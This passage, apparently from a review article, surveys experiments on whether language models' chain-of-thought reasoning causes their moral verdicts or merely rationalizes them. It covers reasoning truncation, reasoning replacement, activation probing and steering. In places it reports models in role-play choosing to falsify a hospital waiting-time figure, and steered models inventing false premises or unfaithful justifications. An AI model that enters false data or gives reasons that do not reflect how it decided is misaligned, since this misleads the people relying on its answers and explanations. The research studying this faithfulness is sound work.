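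| Claude Sonnet 5 | 7.1% | – | 7.5% |

These are net shifts, and most are large. In five of the six models, more reasoning made the model more likely to follow the physical risks rather than a rule about putting people or animals first. The effect didn't grow steadily. Nearly all of Sol's change came with the first increase in reasoning, MiniMax's came only at its highest setting, and Sonnet 5 barely changed.

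A flip rate would be hard to interpret here because a model's choice can change when the same prompt is repeated at the same setting. At the lowest setting, Sol never switched between the two choices on 92% of the prompts, compared with only 25% for MiniMax. A researcher who asked MiniMax once in each mode would find many flips even if reasoning had no effect.

Li and colleagues also varied the length of reasoning by cutting off complete chains of thought from Qwen3.5-27B after 64, 128 or 256 tokens and making the model answer. It put the person or animal first in 28% to 38% of these answers, compared with 66% after the complete reasoning. More reasoning had the opposite effect across all 285 prompts, where turning thinking on lowered the model's rate from 47% to 28%.

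The conflict may come from the choice of scenes. The cutting test used only eight scenes, selected because models often chose the person or animal in them after correctly judging that the object was at greater risk. Cutting off a long argument in the middle also differs from letting a model write a short one, because the cut may remove the point the argument was leading up to.

These stories only partly resemble moral dilemmas. Nobody has to die, and a child who waits in shallow water for 30 seconds loses nothing. Li and colleagues don't treat saving the camera first as the morally right answer. Their results show that reasoning can weaken a model's tendency to put people first when the stakes are low, which is very different from agreeing to push someone off a bridge.

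### Reasoning about something else

Any extra text might change a model's answer, for instance by putting more distance between a tempting detail in the story and the choice. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) added a control task to separate this effect from that of moral reasoning. In one scenario, Dana records emergency-room waiting times at a hospital. The average is 38 minutes, but the hospital will get a bonus if it is below 30, and Dana's job depends on the bonus. The model answers as Dana, choosing whether to enter the true figure, enter a false one or ask for more time. In a separate conversation, it says which option Dana should choose.

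Two small open models, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, sometimes chose an option they had judged wrong, and the incentive made this more likely. The researcher then had them write up to 512 tokens before acting. In one condition they reasoned about what was at stake, and in the control condition they restated the situation in detail without evaluating it.

In OLMo-3, the probability of the rule-breaking option was 7.7 percentage points lower after moral reasoning than after the restatement. In Llama-3.1, it was 35.0 points lower. The two reductions aren't comparable in size, because Llama-3.1 finished its reasoning within the limit 90% of the time and OLMo-3 only 8%. Cutting the restatement short in the same way did not explain either reduction.

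Length alone therefore can't explain the change. Something about the moral task moved the models' actions towards the judgments they had stated separately. In OLMo-3, a single sentence naming the norm, added to the restatement, produced about a third of the effect. Part of the apparent effect of deliberation may therefore come from a reminder that honesty is at stake. Reasoning also reduced rule-breaking by about the same proportion when the incentive was absent.

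The models reasoned freely before giving their own judgments, but at first they chose their actions immediately. Part of the original gap between judgments and actions was therefore a difference between considered and quick answers, so it isn't surprising that reasoning narrowed it.

#### When the rule does harm

In those scenarios, following the rule was nearly always also the less harmful option. Reblitz-Richardson then had Claude and GPT write 270 scenarios in which following the rule leads to more harm, and kept the 264 in which two AI raters confirmed this conflict. An employee can follow a written approval procedure and let someone outside the company suffer a loss, openly break the procedure to prevent the loss, or contact the person who gives approval, which will be too late to prevent it. If deliberation makes models favour the better outcome, it should make them choose to break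 the procedure more often.

Compared with the restatement, moral reasoning lowered the probability of breaking the procedure by 7.6 percentage points in OLMo-3 and 5.0 points in Llama-3.1. OLMo-3 moved towards following the rule, and Llama-3.1 towards contacting the approver. This is the opposite of the effect Greene predicts and counts against a general version of his prediction for models, although the setting is much closer to office work than to a sacrificial dilemma.

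A third model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, flipped mostly in one direction. The researcher compared its immediate choice with its choice after reasoning on 258 of the scenarios, and it changed its choice in 134. In 44 of these, it switched directly between following and breaking the procedure, 42 times to following it and twice to breaking it. Overall, the share of scenarios in which it broke the procedure fell from 54% to 25%.

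The comparison included no non-moral task and no repeated run without reasoning, so an unknown number of the 134 changes would have happened anyway. Random changes would mostly have been towards following the procedure, because the model initially broke it in 140 scenarios and followed it in only 27. That imbalance would produce about five changes towards following the procedure for every one away from it, but the researcher found a ratio of 21 to one.

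## Testing whether the written reasoning produces the verdict or justifies it

A model may write three paragraphs about human dignity before refusing to push the man off the footbridge. Those paragraphs helped cause the refusal only if different reasoning would have changed the verdict. If the model would have refused whatever it wrote, they are a rationalization.

Turning thinking mode on and off can't show whether the written reasoning produces the verdict or justifies it. Most verdicts stay the same, which doesn't prove that the reasoning is rationalization. A judge who forms a first impression and then finds that the evidence supports it hasn't rationalized if contrary evidence would have changed the ruling. A changed verdict doesn't prove that the model's argument changed it, either. The extra text may have mentioned a relevant rule or repeated the number five several times, and either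 could have changed the verdict even if the argument about dignity had no effect.

It helps to split the process into two steps, as Wan, Jia and Li do in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025). The model first writes a chain of thought *r*, then gives a verdict in the light of it:

*P*(verdict) = Σ *P*(*r*) × *P*(verdict | *r*), summed over every chain of thought *r* that the model might write

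The two invented models below judge the footbridge case.

| | Share of chains that argue against pushing | Approves after a chain against | Approves after a chain in favour | Approves overall | Approves without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model L | 95% | 2% | 90% | 6% | 6% |
| Model M | 95% | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% |

Model L's overall rate is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 90%, or about 6%. Turning off reasoning changes neither model's rate, but only Model M rationalizes. Model L's verdict follows from its written reasoning, which nearly always favors the same side.

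### Removing or replacing the reasoning

A researcher can cut a chain of thought short and make the model answer at once. If the verdict is the same after the first sentence as after the last, the later sentences didn't change it. This doesn't show that the reasoning had no effect, though, because the decisive reason may have come in the first sentence. The test on the girl and the camera seems to be the closest to a moral version of this experiment.

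Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, replaced the whole chain of thought in five small models' answers with an ellipsis. The models judged whether a sentence about history contained an anachronism, whether a conclusion followed from its premises, whether a sentence about sport was plausible, and whether some social behaviour was acceptable. None of the questions were moral dilemmas. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, no more than 20% of the answers changed.

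The researchers also replaced the reasoning with a version containing a mistake that pointed to the wrong answer. On the anachronism questions, this changed more than half of every model's answers, although reasoning had raised accuracy by only about one percentage point on average. The models answered about as accurately without reasoning, but they still followed misleading reasoning inserted into their own text, as Model L would.

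Researchers have tried the replacement test on moral cases too. *MoReBench* (2025), a collection of 1,000 moral scenarios with marking criteria written by experts in moral philosophy, includes an experiment on 30 scenarios with two possible actions. Experts wrote about 500 words of reasoning for each action. The researchers recorded what a model chose after its own reasoning, then replaced that reasoning with an expert's. Reasoning for the action the model had already chosen changed its choice 1% to 10% of the time, and reasoning for the other action changed it 81% to 92% of the time. Two of the three models were OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek R1. The third is a Qwen model in the paper's text but GPT-5-mini in its results table. The table is probably wrong, because outsiders can't edit GPT-5-mini's hidden reasoning.

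The researchers conclude that the chain of thought is probably faithful in these cases, meaning that it reflects how the model decides. The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that these models are unlike Model M. It can't show how often they would have written the opposing argument themselves.

It also cannot show which part of the inserted text changed the choice. Someone who argues for an action usually states that it is the right one, and a model could follow that statement while ignoring the argument. To check, a researcher could keep the expert's conclusion but replace the argument with an irrelevant one, for example that the man on the bridge is wearing a green coat. If the choice changed just as often, the expert's reasons would have had no effect.

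#### When the model starts out confident

Wan and colleagues tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on questions about common sense, social situations and mathematics, again without moral dilemmas. They measured a model's initial belief by the probability it gave each answer before reasoning. When Mistral 7B was initially confident on the common-sense questions, it wrote shorter reasoning, explained its favoured answer more and the alternatives less, and was more likely to keep its initial answer. The researchers call this confirmation bias. They also found that a sentence stating a conclusion, such as that one option is the most appropriate, strongly influenced the final answer.

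Some of this pattern would appear even without bias, because easy questions need little argument and a correct first answer doesn't need to change. Better evidence of bias comes from questions where the model's first answer was confident but wrong, because reasoning often failed to correct it.

The researchers then gave one model's reasoning to another that had favoured a different answer. On the common-sense and social questions, the second model switched to the answer the reasoning supported in 38% to 51% of cases when it had been confident, and in 57% to 83% when it had been unsure. The higher figures in *MoReBench* may reflect the larger models, the longer arguments or the choice of questions, since a model may not strongly favour any one answer to a dilemma selected because reasonable people disagree about it.

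### Asking for the verdict before or after the reasons

When a model gives its verdict first, the reasons that follow can't have produced it, because the model computes each token only from the text before it. The reasons may still be accurate, since they can name a consideration that the model's internal computation used to reach the verdict.

Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, compared reasoning written before the verdict with reasoning written after it in more than 50 models. Their study, known as MoralLens, used 640 vignettes in the style of the Moral Machine. In one, a car must kill either a doctor or a criminal. The two groups at risk were equal in size in half of the vignettes and unequal in the other half. Another model sorted the reasons into 16 kinds, eight based on outcomes (such as saving more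 lives) and eight based on duties (such as treating everyone equally). The researchers scored the balance between the two types from −1 (all duties) to +1 (all outcomes).

| | Verdict first | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| Balance of reasons | +0.23 | +0.05 |
| Saved the larger group | 64% | 79% |

Models gave relatively more duty-based reasons, and relatively fewer outcome-based ones, when they reasoned before the verdict than when they explained it afterwards. On average, the reasons written first were still almost evenly balanced between the two, although the researchers describe chains of thought as favouring duties. Those reasons leaned clearly towards duties only in the vignettes about gender.

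The second row seems to show the opposite, since the models talked less about outcomes but saved more people. The way reasons were categorised partly explains this. Choosing to save one doctor over five criminals because the doctor will contribute more to society counts as outcome-based reasoning. Insisting that all lives are equal counts as duty-based, and models that did so more often also tended to save the larger group. Samway and colleagues suggest that models that decide first rely on associations with kinds of people, such as doctors and criminals, and then justify the choice by its outcome. This fits the figures, but they did not test it. They also acknowledge that some reasons, such as protecting the vulnerable, could belong in either category.

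The 15-point difference shows that writing reasons first can change the verdict, but not that the stated reasons caused the change. As further evidence, the researchers report that reasons written before the verdict were a better predictor of how often a model saved the larger group than reasons written afterwards. But this is a correlation across models. A model already inclined to save more people will probably both mention numbers and choose the larger group, even if mentioning numbers has no effect on its choice. The researchers say they can't establish causality.

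The researchers also paired six models trained to reason with similar ordinary models that had been told to reason step by step. The reasoning models chose to save the larger group more often in all six pairs, and in five their reasons leaned further towards outcomes. So the shift towards duties in the main comparison isn't a general result of thinking longer.

The balance of reasons also predicted the verdicts poorly across 12 versions of one model, each trained on a different set of preferred answers. Two versions had almost the same balance (+0.26 and +0.27), but one saved the larger group 57% of the time and the other 66%.

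### Kohlberg's stages and reasons that don't fit the choice

If a model gives reasons for one choice but makes another, the reasons probably didn't produce the choice. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* looks for such mismatches using a scale from the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who proposed that moral reasoning develops through six stages. The researchers gave 13 models six dilemmas, including the trolley problem and the Heinz dilemma about stealing a drug. Other models assigned a stage to each of more than 600 answers.

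| Stage | What the reasons appeal to | Typical share in people | Share in the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Avoiding punishment | 5% | 0% |
| 2 | Self-interest | 10% | 1% |
| 3 | What others expect | 15% | 3% |
| 4 | Rules and law | 50% | 10% |
| 5 | Abstract principles, such as rights | 15% | 55% |
| 6 | Universal ethics | 5% | 31% |

Stages 5 and 6 account for 86% of the models' answers and about 20% of people's. Telling the models to reason step by step, or to answer as a moral philosopher, made no significant difference. The models' justifications and choices were strongly associated overall, but some models gave stage 5 or 6 justifications for choices that the researchers considered typical of stage 3 or 4. The researchers call this moral decoupling and found it most in gpt-oss-120b, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B.

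The researchers take both results as support for their moral ventriloquism hypothesis. The models' high-stage reasoning is weak evidence for it, because sophisticated reasoning can produce a verdict just as crude reasoning can. Models also learn from text written largely by educated adults, including philosophers, so there is little reason to expect them to pass through a child's stages first.

Decoupling, a mismatch between the stage of the reasoning and the stage of the choice, would be better evidence, but finding it requires researchers to assign a stage to each choice. Kohlberg's stages classify the reasons people give for a choice. Someone can say that Heinz should not steal because he would go to prison (stage 1), because stealing is against the law (stage 4) or because a society needs laws that everyone can rely on (stage 5). All three reasons support the same choice, so an apparent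 mismatch may only reflect which stage the researchers expected for that choice.

The scoring has other problems. The judging models had been through similar post-training, and no human raters checked their work. The researchers credit part of their human baseline to the Moral Machine, which recorded people's choices, not their stages. They also acknowledge that the highest stages resemble what post-training rewards, so finding high scores after such training may be close to circular. They counter that a model trained mainly for programming scored lower, but that model averaged 5.33, above GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 at 5.22 and the general-purpose Qwen3-32B at 5.00.

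They also describe the models as too consistent across dilemmas to be responding to the differences between them. But two answers can belong to the same stage and contain entirely different arguments. For example, a person who appeals to rights in a case about theft and in one about a broken promise may be making a different argument each time.

Other signs of careful thought in the text can mislead as well. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* also tested four reasoning models, and their verdicts still changed substantially depending on how they were asked. Three of the models showed their reasoning. Their verdicts agreed across three ways of asking in 37.9% of cases when the reasoning included rechecking every time, compared with 76.2% when it never did. The researchers regard one model's constant second-guessing as a performance. But a hard dilemma could cause both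 the rechecking and the unstable verdicts, and the correlation between rechecking and agreement was weak (−0.27).

### Reading the answer before the reasoning

With access to a model's weights, researchers can look for the verdict in its internal activity before it has written any reasoning. Cox and colleagues recorded this activity, a long list of numbers, at the last token of each prompt. They averaged it over the questions that the model went on to answer "yes" and over those it went on to answer "no", then subtracted one average from the other:

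*w* = average activity before a "yes" − average activity before a "no"

The result is a direction in the space of possible activity. If the activity for a new question points in a similar direction, the method predicts "yes". The researchers measured its accuracy with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" question gets a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" question. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

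| Task | Average gain in accuracy from reasoning | AUC across five models |
|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 1 point | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Acceptable social behaviour | 0 points | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Plausible sentences about sport | 9 points | 0.81 to 0.96 |
| Logical deduction | 10 points | 0.69 to 0.88 |

The answers were easiest to predict on the tasks where reasoning added least. On the social task, which is the closest to moral judgment, the model's activity before the reasoning predicted the answer almost perfectly.

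This doesn't prove that the models had already decided. A teacher can predict that a good pupil will answer "12" to 7 + 5, even if the pupil has to work it out. Most of the social questions probably had a fairly clear answer, since the models got more than 80% right on average without reasoning. If the activity encodes only that the behaviour sounds bad, it will still predict the verdict of any sensible reasoning. A better test would use a vignette on which the model's verdict varies from run to run.

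Existing data show that some verdicts aren't fixed by the end of the prompt. For example, o1-mini answered the same footbridge prompt sometimes with "yes" and sometimes with "no". The model's activity at the end of an identical prompt should be the same every time, apart from tiny numerical differences, so the variation in its answers must have come from the sampling that followed.

When a model gives different verdicts on the same dilemma, the difference may not come from its reasoning. The model may have finished its chain of thought undecided and drawn the verdict at random. With an open model, a researcher can test this by saving 100 chains of thought and sampling the verdict 20 times after each. If the verdicts after each chain nearly all agree, but differ from one chain to another, then the text of the chain determines the verdict. Even then, an opening phrase such as "Killing is never"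 might have determined everything after it, including the reasons.

#### What the activity encodes in moral dilemmas

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained classifiers to find directions in a model's activity for six kinds of moral concern, such as care and loyalty. The direction for a dilemma between two concerns was partly a combination of their separate directions, but most of it was specific to the conflict. Reblitz-Richardson takes this to mean that the model represents the conflict itself and not a judgment that has already resolved it. This is only weak evidence against the model reaching a verdict before it writes its reasoning, because a model could represent both the conflict and a verdict.

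*Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) examines the reasoning process more closely, testing whether a model's internal activity reveals which ethical framework it is using at each of four reasoning steps. This doesn't show whether the verdict came first, because a model could change frameworks several times while heading for the same verdict.

### Changing the answer from inside

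If the direction that predicts an answer also helps to cause it, pushing the activity along that direction should change the answer. Cox and colleagues added a multiple of *w* to the activity at every token after the prompt:

new activity = old activity + *α* × *w*

A positive *α* pushes the model towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". The comparison was an equally strong push in a random direction at right angles to *w*. Pushing along *w* was more effective in every case. The random pushes also changed answers, and as they grew stronger, the share of answers they changed generally levelled off at about half, as it would if the model were guessing.

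When the push led them to a wrong answer, some models invented a false premise that supported it, which the researchers call confabulation. One model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Others stated true premises and drew a conclusion that didn't follow, which the researchers call non-entailment. In the footbridge case, a model pushed towards approval might confabulate that the man had volunteered to die. A non-entailing answer might explain why nobody may use a person as a means, and then approve of pushing him.

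Non-entailment is evidence that the written premises didn't produce the answer. Confabulation is more ambiguous because the push may have fixed the answer first, and the model then generated a false premise to support it, or the push may have produced the false premise, and the answer then followed from it. The push also continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have changed that answer directly. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest ending the push before the final answer. They also tried the method on one reasoning model, with some success in predicting its answers but little in changing them, so the results may not carry over to models trained to use their reasoning.

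#### The same method on moral verdicts

The closest moral experiment involves no written reasoning. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) had 14 open models complete phrases such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally". They used 227 pairs of phrases that differed by one to three tokens. In each model, they copied the output of attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier tokens, from one version of a phrase to the other and looked for heads that shifted the verdict.

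They then disabled ten of these heads while the models judged 400 scenarios from an existing set of moral questions. This removed 37% to 39% of the difference between the models' responses to acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, while disabling ten random heads removed only 1% to 3%. The heads therefore help produce a moral verdict and don't merely reflect it. They were about as important when the models judged whether something was rude, unwise, ugly or badly argued, so they seem to serve evaluation in general.

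No published study seems to have combined these methods on a sacrificial dilemma by predicting the verdict before a chain of thought, changing the activity that predicts it, and following what the model then writes. A researcher could do this with an open model and new pairs of stories like those about the poisoned man, changing the activity only before the first word of reasoning. If the model then gave reasons for the new verdict and kept it, its initial leaning would have shaped both the reasons and the verdict. If the reasoning led back to the original verdict, it would have corrected the leaning. Changing the activity in a random direction would show how often either result occurs by chance.

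### The same question about people

Psychologists can make it harder for a person to reason, though they can't delete the person's reasoning or replace it with someone else's. In 2007, Gutierrez and Giner-Sorolla made reasoning harder by giving people a second task while they made moral judgments. According to Leibo and colleagues, the effects of rationalization disappeared under this cognitive load, but the judgment remained. In the dumbfounding interviews, an attention task also made people less able to justify their verdicts but didn't change the verdicts.

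Both results fit Haidt's view that the verdict comes first. They resemble the finding by Cox and colleagues that most answers stay the same when the reasoning is removed, and they have the same limitation. They show that people can reach the verdict without the reasons, but not that it would have stayed the same with better reasons. A person like Model L would also give the same verdict under load. Load can also affect the process of judging. Greene's digit-search task slowed utilitarian verdicts but not deontological ones, which suggests that deliberation plays some part in utilitarian verdicts.

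Leibo and colleagues explain the load result by distinguishing two kinds of norm. An explicit norm is a rule that a person can state, such as a law. Applying it requires holding a series of steps in mind, which a second task interrupts. An implicit norm is a habit built up through repetition, like knowing how close to stand to a stranger. It produces a judgment in one short step, which a second task hardly disturbs. In a language model, an implicit norm corresponds to a tendency stored in the weights, and an explicit norm corresponds to an instruction or argument in the text the model is reading.

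#### Deliberation as a learned habit

Leibo and colleagues propose that deliberation is a learned habit for settling conflicts between likely answers. On this view, a person settles on the answer they can defend by the standards of their community. An economist has learned to offer a calculation, for example, and a lawyer has learned to cite a precedent. Post-training could give a model a similar habit, because raters tend to prefer answers that come with acceptable reasons.

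Written reasoning can still correct a mistake. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The first answer that comes to mind for the price of the ball is 10 cents. Writing out the equations gives 5 cents, and those steps can make a model more likely to give that answer. The same process can therefore both produce an answer and justify it. But anyone can check that 5 cents and $1.05 add up to $1.10. The footbridge case has no such check, so a model may produce an argument because it sounds acceptable to people who already hold the verdict.

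The theory also makes the stronger claim that nobody can reason their way out of a position rooted in an implicit norm, because such norms change through repetition, not argument. In the replacement experiment in *MoReBench*, inserting one argument reversed most choices, which may look like a counterexample. Leibo and colleagues could reply that the scenarios were dilemmas, in which no norm was firm and either answer was available. That reply is reasonable, but the theory risks explaining every result if a norm counts as firm only when arguments fail to change it.

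Researchers can fix this by measuring how firm the first answer is before inserting the argument, as Wan and colleagues did with common-sense questions. They could ask a model for its verdict on each of many vignettes 100 times without reasoning, then insert opposing arguments of equal length and quality. If the theory is right, the arguments should often change verdicts that split 60 to 40 and rarely change unanimous ones. *MoReBench* reports only averages over its 30 scenarios, so readers can't tell whether this happened.
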